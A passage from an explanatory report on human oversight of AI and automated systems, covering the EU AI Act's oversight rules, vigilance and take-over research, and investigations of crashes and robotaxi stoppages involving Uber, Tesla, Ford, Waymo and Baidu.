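- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The right to disregard the output is the most important of these for an officer with a face match. The stop button matters more where a system acts by itself.

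The duty about automation bias requires a company only to enable the overseer to stay aware of the bias, and awareness may not prevent it. An officer who knows about the bias can still trust a score of 96% too much.

Under an additional rule, an organisation that uses remote biometric identification may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover one-to-one checks, such as a gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph. It doesn't cover number plates either, because a plate isn't biometric data.

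The two people can come from the same organisation. One of them can be the person who operates the system, according to a recital (an explanatory paragraph of the Act) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A camera operator and the officer in the street could therefore be enough.

However, the two-person check doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The police might then need only one person to confirm a match, while a private security firm would need two, if other laws let it use such a system at all. The police may have good reason to skip the second check, such as when a suspect is about to board a train. But they can also arrest the person, so the exception removes the check where a mistake can do the most harm.

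### Traffic lights, vehicles and the new dates

The police have had to follow Article 5 since February 2025, but Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

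| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Article 5's limits on real-time identification |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act, but not the high-risk rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, police dispatch and safety components in road traffic |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices |

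The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. But high-risk systems of a type already on the market when their rules start get a grace period if their design stays the same. Some cameras may therefore go without the new oversight features for longer than the table suggests.

How the amendments treat traffic lights depends on the term "safety component". They define it as a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that only improves performance or convenience doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

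Suppose a city buys software that adjusts green times to shorten queues, while the junction's controller and conflict monitor block every dangerous combination of lights. The seller can argue that the software only improves performance. But if the software can also cut the pedestrian phase to three seconds, a fault could put someone in front of a moving car, and the software should count as a safety component. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary by the European transport partnership ERTICO, gives "traffic management infrastructure" as an example of what the December 2027 rules cover. This example is too broad because much of that infrastructure has no safety function.

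The AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to vehicle law. Nearly all of the Act, including Article 14, doesn't apply directly to products covered by Section B of Annex I, which lists the EU's rules for approving cars. The Act's text doesn't support ERTICO's listing of vehicle safety components under August 2028. Lawmakers expect vehicle law to adopt matching requirements "in due course" but give no date. For now, the requirements for how closely a driver must watch the road are in rules such as UN Regulation 171, and the Act doesn't determine who is responsible for a crash.

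### What makes a human decision real

Data-protection authorities look at what the person actually contributes to a decision. An officer who presses "confirm" on every alert arguably satisfies the rule against decisions based solely on a system's output, but where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to treat the system as if it were making the decisions.

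Its advice, which it doesn't present as a legal interpretation, comes down to four main conditions. For an officer with a face match, they would look something like this:

- **Information.** The officer sees both pictures at a useful size, knows how reliable the system is in poor light, and can find out why the person is on the watchlist.
- **Competence.** The officer has trained on real mistakes by the system as well as its successes. The EDPS cites research in which direct experience of failures during training reduced automation bias.
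- **Time.** The officer doesn't have another five alerts waiting.
- **Authority.** The officer can let the person walk on without having to fear for their career if the match later turns out to be right.

Formal authority to overrule a system isn't enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers were allowed to change the result. But the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule the algorithm, and that some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes. Those advisers lacked all four conditions, although a description of the system would have shown a human making the decision.

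The EDPS also wants operators to have "fitting intentions", meaning that they try to protect the people affected. An organisation's targets can undermine this. If a police force counts stops per alert, for example, even well-trained officers have a reason to stop people.

A two-person check also depends on how the two people work together. They can judge the match one after the other, or at the same time without knowing each other's answer. Suppose each of them wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If their errors are unrelated, both accept only 4%. If the second person always follows the first, the figure stays at 20%. The AI Act requires the two to verify the match "separately", but Article 14 doesn't say whether the second may know what the first decided. The EDPS thinks judging at the same time reduces this influence and suits fast, safety-critical work. It also suggests that people could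 record their own judgement before they see the system's. For example, an officer could compare the two faces before seeing the score.

Regulators have no settled way to check any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether the oversight works. Laux illustrates the weakness of a checklist with an employer who hands the overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks the box for "instructed". He would rather test whether the person can use the instructions, though he accepts that this is slow and expensive. He also said that the international standards body ISO was far from finishing its standard on human oversight.

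For face matches, at least, a test needn't be very expensive. Airport security systems insert fictional threats into X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. A police force could similarly show its officers matches it knows to be false and count how many they reject, as long as it ends the exercise before anyone approaches a member of the public.

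## Can a person notice a failure and take over in time?

A driver supervising a car on a motorway may go weeks without a serious mistake by the software, then have a few seconds to notice one and correct it. Airport screeners see fictional threats often enough to keep expecting real ones, but nobody can safely put a fictional lorry in front of a driver. Psychologists were studying jobs that involve watching for rare events long before cars could steer themselves.

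### What watching does to people

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force worried that its radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test, described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), in which people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in one small step a second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the second, and the rate rose little over the rest of the two-hour watch.

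A road is more interesting than a blank clock, so a driver's attention may last longer. But a good driving system makes far fewer than twelve serious mistakes in half an hour. Mackworth found that people's performance declined much less when someone told them after each signal whether they had caught it, so the decline depends partly on how the job is set up.

Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied operators in industrial plants, described a different problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but the operator's skill has faded from lack of use.

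In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer, which then failed. After the failure, people who had left the decisions to the computer took longer to decide on their own. They had noticed the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant. A driver in the same position might see brake lights ahead without realizing that their own car isn't going to slow down.

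Better software can make both problems worse. Take a driver who covers 15,000 km a year. If the software needs a correction every 100 km, the driver makes 150 corrections a year and stays in practice. If it needs one every 10,000 km, the driver makes one or two. The driver also has less reason to look. At 100 km/h, someone who checks the road every five seconds makes 720 checks between failures in the first car and 72,000 in the second. Almost every glance at a phone in the second car has no bad consequences, so the driver learns that looking away is safe. (These failure rates are invented.)

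Research in other fields fits this account. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, cites studies of air traffic control, aviation and simulated industrial plants in which people were less likely to detect a failure if the system rarely failed. The safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed did learn to brake before their software went wrong, but it failed often enough that they knew where to expect trouble.

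### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. They measured take-over time from the moment an alert sounded or a hazard appeared to the moment the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres in that average time.

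The standard deviation describes the spread among 520 averages, each for a group of people under one set of conditions. Those averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and individuals vary more. Martens and Zhang (2020) warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some participants could have taken much longer than their group's average, and that collisions come from these outliers. Times also tended to vary more in conditions with a slower average. A manufacturer with a million cars on the road therefore has to plan for drivers who take far longer than 2.72 seconds.

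To find out what slows people down, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same studies.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a hand-held device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic, compared with none* | 0.49 s slower |
| A visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Any alert, compared with no alert | 0.58 s faster |
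| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Alert with sound, compared with a visual alert only* | 1.41 s faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 37 metres further before the driver takes over if the driver is holding a phone. Much of the delay may come from putting the phone down, since a visual task that leaves the hands free adds far less.

Drivers do better on a second takeover, which is a reason to distrust the overall average. A participant in an experiment may have handled a failure ten minutes earlier, while a driver on the road may not have faced one in months. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and participants in a simulator know that a researcher has probably planned something.

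People also take longer to take over when they have more time. They took an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, drivers took nearly 20 seconds, presumably because they saw no need to hurry. The overall average is therefore a poor measure of how fast people can act.

*Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* covers 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 systems and associates alerts with takeover times about 65% shorter. It also links heavier traffic with faster takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found slower ones, so the effect of traffic is unsettled. Both reviews suggest that drivers respond faster when alerted, but a Level 2 driver often gets no alert because the software hasn't detected its own mistake.

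All these times end at the driver's first action, which could be the wrong one. Martens and Zhang stress that their analysis didn't measure how well people took over. Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds studied that in a driving simulator for *Transition to Manual* (2014). Drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds before their steering settled. At 100 km/h, a car travels about a kilometre in that time.

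Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss found that drivers given more time to take over did so later but better. According to one, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and another suggested that ten seconds is adequate. UN Regulation 157 normally gives a Level 3 driver ten seconds, which is therefore reasonable for a first response but won't always be enough for someone to drive well again.

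### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing driving software in a modified Volvo SUV in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person on board, sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. At 9:58, on a lit street with a 45 mph limit, the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

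The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did with that information.

| Time before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and unknown object, in turn | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
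| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Recognised an emergency, but held back from braking |
| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Every time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept treating her as something new even though she was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also left crossing outside a crosswalk out of the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian, although the company trained its operators to expect it.

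The delay at 1.2 seconds was deliberate. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its engineers made the software wait one second, without alerting the operator, before any emergency braking. After that second, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

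Avoiding a crash then depended on Vasquez. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The last glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

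Streaming service records show that the Uber backup driver's account was playing a television show throughout the trip. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a company phone, which would also have taken her eyes off the road.

An attentive operator would probably have stopped in time, or at least hit Herzberg more slowly, but with little time to spare. The NTSB thought even a careful driver might not have seen her when the sensors did, because the car was still on a curve. It reached the straight 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 metres away. The NTSB calculated that an operator then had to brake fully within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. This estimate is slightly cautious, because a car braking to a stop covers only half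 the distance it would cover at full speed in the same time. Allowing for that gives about 2.6 seconds, and drivers in urgent simulator situations took 2.25 seconds on average.

Automatic braking might have needed less time. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its emergency braking switched on. The simulated car began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 variations it avoided her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, which favours its product. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard XC90 towards a dummy with a bicycle in similar conditions, and it also avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

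The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, partly so it could run more cars. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but managers rarely looked at the video. When they did, they found that 18 operators had broken the phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

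Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but in September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. Nobody could have responded usefully to an alert that came 0.2 seconds before the impact. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and doing so would have given her a few seconds to respond. Uber made the mistake of relying on one person to watch the road, night after night, on a route she had already supervised 73 times.

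### Tesla and the drivers who got no warning

Vasquez was a trained employee, but owners of Level 2 cars do similar work without training. American investigators are still finding crashes in which neither the owner nor the software reacted.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's supervised driving system behaves when glare, fog or dust blinds its cameras. The software should detect this and tell the driver to take over. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that often comes before a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes. EcoloAuto's *L’enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla* reports that one crash was fatal and two caused injuries, and that NHTSA will examine six more incidents.

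In each crash NHTSA reviewed, the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, and gave no warning until immediately before the impact, if at all. Tesla later updated the software, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Koopman's objection to remote assistance is that software can't request help with a problem it hasn't detected. These crashes show that the objection also applies when the driver is in the car, though nine crashes among 3.2 million cars can't establish how often the software fails this way.

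NHTSA opened another investigation in 2025, into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while driving themselves under supervision. The incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. Over the past decade, the agency has also opened 46 special investigations of crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, and more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*).

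One of the 46 shows why it isn't enough to know that the system was on. In June 2026, a Tesla in Katy, Texas, drove down a residential street at over 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but NTSB investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. If so, the driver introduced the error, and a supervised car needs protection against such errors too.

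The latest reports are harder to interpret. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly crashes from partly redacted federal records. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two in which Teslas were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons. The software may have stopped the cars by mistake, or it may have stopped them on purpose because the driver was no longer responding, which would be a safeguard that created a new danger. Investigators need the redacted text to determine which happened.

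### Two Ford drivers who didn't brake

The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, and both of their drivers died. Both crashes happened at night at over 70 mph. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered before the crashes, according to NTSB (2026).

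The driver in San Antonio was probably looking at the navigation screen (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). The driver in Philadelphia was drunk and using a phone. She was also driving at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and a car needs more than two and a half times as much distance to brake from 72 mph as from 45 mph.

The NTSB reports that in San Antonio, a woman driving ahead of the Ford noticed the stopped Honda, though its lights were off, and changed lanes. In Philadelphia, it says, a driver ahead of the Ford swerved around the stationary cars but then lost control and hit the barriers. So people who were driving for themselves could see both hazards in time to steer around them.

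Ford points out that the NTSB found no defect or equipment failure in BlueCruise. The design could still be bad, because the system worked as Ford intended and still let two drivers stop paying attention. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, which cites confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019, Ford found during development that some drivers misunderstood the features, stopped watching the road or didn't respond to warnings. Ford says it improved the displays and messages before the launch and has found no sign of confusion in its research since then.

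### Does partial automation lower the crash rate?

We can't tell from a handful of crash investigations whether people can notice a failure and take over in time, because nobody investigates the journeys on which a driver caught the mistake. To compare crash rates, we need to know how many miles people drove with the system on, which roads they used, and how often they crashed.

Ford has reported 32 crashes since 2021 in which its technology may have been engaged, and three were fatal. When The Wall Street Journal reported that count, Ford said its customers had driven more than half a billion miles with its BlueCruise system. That makes up to six fatal crashes per billion miles. American interstates see very roughly five to ten deaths per billion miles, so BlueCruise looks about average. But three crashes are too few to give a precise rate. A true rate anywhere between about one and 18 fatal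 crashes per billion miles could plausibly produce three in half a billion. *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that customers have since passed one billion hands-free miles, so a new count of crashes would narrow the range a little.

The crash counts may also be too low. US law doesn't require these systems to record data in a crash, and the NTSB says that, as a result, manufacturers often can't report such crashes properly. NHTSA suspects that limits in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

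Tesla's larger numbers aren't much clearer. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of the company, counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in the first nine months of 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier, and argues that crashes grew faster than mileage. But the share of driving away from highways also rose, from 36% to 42%. Cities usually have more crashes per mile, so the overall rate could rise even if the system hadn't become more dangerous on any street. Tesla's favourable comparisons have the same problem. A fair comparison needs similar roads, cars and drivers.

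Insurance records come closer to this, because researchers can compare cars of the same model with and without a feature. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Highway Loss Data Institute, two research organisations funded by American insurers, made this comparison for Nissan and BMW cars in 2024. They found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what simpler safety features already prevented. The evidence is much better for one of those simpler features, automatic emergency braking with a collision warning. Mukherjee and colleagues cite research by Jessica Cicchino (2017) in which it cut rear-end crashes by about 50% and those with injuries by 56%.

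Insurance records usually show whether a car has a system but not whether it was on. If drivers use partial automation for a tenth of their mileage and it halves their crashes over those miles, their total crashes fall by only about 5%, which a study could easily miss. The cars in these studies were also older than today's Teslas and Fords. The studies therefore don't rule out a modest benefit, but manufacturers who claim a large one should have to show it with data that outsiders can check.

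### Would better driver monitoring fix it?

Manufacturers and regulators often reply that a camera can keep the driver's eyes on the road. The Journal paraphrases Ford as saying that assisted driving with BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention". Both Mach-Es had a camera to check whether the driver was paying attention.

The driver-monitoring camera didn't do enough in either car, and the NTSB found that the monitoring missed glances away from the road. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the driver in San Antonio received two alerts to watch the road about 30 seconds before the crash but still didn't react to the Honda. The NTSB still recommended better monitoring, which makes sense because a camera that misses some glances can be improved.

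Some evidence suggests that reminders change what drivers do. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's older system, which checked for a hand on the wheel. After the first week, they let far fewer reminders escalate. But this shows only that they had learnt to respond to the first reminder, which a driver can do with a quick tug on the wheel before going back to a phone.

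The evidence on crashes is weaker. NHTSA counted 211 frontal crashes involving Autopilot in which an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or soften it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on driver attention. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change was enough, partly because some of the updated cars had crashed. Those crashes don't prove that the update failed, because even a good safeguard wouldn't prevent every crash. To test whether stricter monitoring reduces crashes, Tesla could give it to a random half of its cars for a few months and compare the two groups. Tesla already changes its monitoring through software updates, so the test would cost little.

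The Tempe crash suggests that monitoring could catch a driver's habit of looking away, but might not catch a single glance in time to prevent a crash. UN Regulation 171 allows a car to wait five seconds before it first asks the driver to look at the road. Vasquez's last glance down lasted about five seconds, so a car that only just met the rule would have warned her at about the moment she looked up by herself, too late to stop. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. Under the same rule, the car would have told her to take control after 13 seconds at the latest and begun to stop after 18. Uber's camera recorded her habit of looking away, but nobody was checking the video.

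## Can a small remote staff serve a whole fleet?

A remote assistant only answers questions and doesn't have to watch the road, so one person can serve many vehicles as long as few of them need help at the same time.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, one for every 43. The fleet has grown since then. Waymo recalled about 3,900 robotaxis in June and about 4,500 in November, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo doesn't seem to have published a newer staff figure, but if it still had 70 agents on duty, each would now serve about 64 vehicles.

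Seventy agents may be plenty on an ordinary day. Waymo's vehicles were giving over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour averaged over day and night. That leaves the 70 agents about 105 seconds of working time for each ride. If every ride produced one request and each request took an agent 30 seconds to answer, only 20 of the 70 would be busy on average.

### Why waits grow so suddenly

Call centres have the same staffing problem, and their managers start with a simple formula:

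a = λh,

where λ is the number of requests per hour, h is the time an agent spends on each one (in hours), and a is the average number of agents busy. This average, called the load, has to stay below the number of agents on duty, n. If requests arrive at random, the average wait is

W = C × h / (n − a),

where C is the chance that a new request finds every agent busy. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out how to calculate C for telephone exchanges in 1917. The important part is n − a, the number of agents to spare. As it shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit.

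The table applies Erlang's method to 70 agents who spend one minute on each request. (The one minute is an assumption.)

| Requests per hour | Average number of agents busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3,360 | 56 | 0.2 s |
| 3,780 | 63 | 2.5 s |
| 3,990 | 66.5 | 10 s |
| 4,158 | 69.3 | 77 s |
| 4,620 | All 70 | Keeps growing; 6 min after an hour |

Requests rise by only 24% between the first and fourth rows, but the wait grows from almost nothing to more than a minute. A manager looking at the first two rows might reasonably conclude that the staff can handle a bit more work.

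At the same load, requests wait longer for a small team than for a large one. If seven agents are busy 90% of the time, the average wait is about a minute, compared with 2.5 seconds for 70 agents. This matters because Waymo's agents aren't interchangeable. Only its Event Response Team, which works entirely in the United States, is certified for complex tasks such as coordinating with emergency services and handling the aftermath of a collision. Waymo hasn't said how many of the 70 agents belong to that team, so vehicles could wait a long time for one of its members while other agents are idle.

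Outsiders can't put real numbers into the formula, because the seven companies questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey won't disclose how often their staff step in. To judge whether there are enough staff, a regulator needs to know how many requests came in during the busiest hour and how long the vehicles waited.

### The San Francisco blackout

On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars began to stop at junctions and in traffic lanes.

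The city's fullest account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with California's utilities regulator. It includes figures volunteered by Waymo, which show that 829 of the company's vehicles were operating in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. and had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, or nearly two per vehicle. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to fetch it.

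The 96% is less reassuring than it sounds because a car that blocked a lane for 50 minutes and then drove away would count as a success. Waymo gave the regulator more detail but claimed confidentiality for it, so the city doesn't know how long the stoppages lasted or where they happened. The other 4% comes to about 64 cars. Waymo later said that its own crews and tow trucks retrieved 62 and first responders moved two, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The city's records, however, show that first responders moved cars in at least four incidents.

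The fire department's records describe three cases in which a stopped Waymo got in the way of an emergency:

- Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic. They had to move it to make room for the units behind them.
- At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out for an address near 7th Street, and a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. City staff asked Waymo's hotline at 5:28 to move the car, and at 5:55 they called again to ask when a crew would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.
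- At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a building fire near Grant Avenue. The city sent messages telling robotaxi companies to avoid the area, but a Waymo blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher who rang the hotline was still on hold at 5:53.

Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There were about 40% more emergency calls than usual that day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself.

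SFMTA counted 42 incidents with automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved stopped Waymos that blocked buses or other public transport, and one of the blocked transit vehicles was 41 minutes late. SFMTA thinks these numbers are too low because staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports. It also says the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. The increase is still too large to dismiss, even though the dark traffic lights would have caused jams without any robotaxis.

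### Waymo's explanation

Waymo gave its account three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Before crossing at a dark signal, its cars sometimes ask a person to confirm that it's safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. On 20 December its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike". The resulting backlog left cars standing in the road.

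Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, but a rough calculation shows what would have to be true for the explanation to hold. If 70 agents received one request for each of 7,000 dark signals, spread evenly over four hours, they would have 144 seconds of working time per request. All 70 would be fully occupied only if requests took that long on average. If each request took 30 seconds, 15 agents would be enough on average.

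One request per signal is probably an overestimate, because Waymo says its cars ask only occasionally. The total number of requests therefore doesn't explain the backlog by itself. The requests may have arrived in bursts. If half of the 7,000 came within a single half-hour and took a minute each, Waymo would have needed 117 agents. Answers may also have taken several minutes, or many agents may have been unavailable for these requests.

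Poor handling of the queue could have added to the delay. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* (Stanford CIS website), describes a general weakness in the industry's systems for sorting and assigning requests, and warns that delays can spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Suppose ten are stuck in a line and the front car was the last to send a request. If agents handle requests in the order they arrive, they will answer nine cars that can't move before they reach the one blocking them. By then, the scene around those nine may have changed, and they may have to send new requests.

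Waymo has since sent its fleet an update that alerts the cars to regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions with less hesitation. It also told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and set up a triage system. But its representatives wouldn't say how many extra people it had hired, how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote operators it had for each vehicle, according to KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation planning agency. City departments wanted Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" messages straight into its software. Waymo was willing to discuss this but wouldn't commit to it.

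The update is a sensible fix for dark traffic lights, but the next large disruption had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos stalled in the crowds around San Francisco's fireworks show, and more than 30 got stuck in its only parking area, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymos waiting behind a disabled one instead of driving round it. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and said it had served other large events successfully, including World Cup matches. It isn't clear whether a backlog of requests played any part.

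### California's 30-second rule

A 2024 California law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. If the rule had been in force during the blackout and Waymo had complied, dispatchers would have spent at most about 15 minutes on hold in total across their 31 calls.

Neither the state nor the companies appear to have published figures on how often the companies meet the limit. *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that the same package of rules lets police issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. An officer can witness an illegal U-turn, but nobody can judge the phone line unless somebody records and publishes call times. An average for ordinary days wouldn't be enough,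 because the line matters most on the few days when everyone is calling.

Answering a call quickly doesn't get the car moved. In the ambulance's case, city staff had already asked for the car's removal at 5:28 and were still waiting for a crew 27 minutes later. The fire department's deputy chief told the March hearing that firefighters sometimes reach a remote operator who then can't move the vehicle. A newer law comes closer to addressing this problem. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state will fine companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. It will also require companies to report response times, but only from July 2028. Thirty minutes is a long time for someone waiting for an ambulance, but the fine gives companies a reason to pay for field crews as well as phone staff.

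### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed in the cars for nearly two hours (Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026)).

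One passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, he pressed the emergency button and reached an agent, who blamed a network fault, offered a refund and suggested that he get out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The system cut off another passenger's emergency calls, and he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

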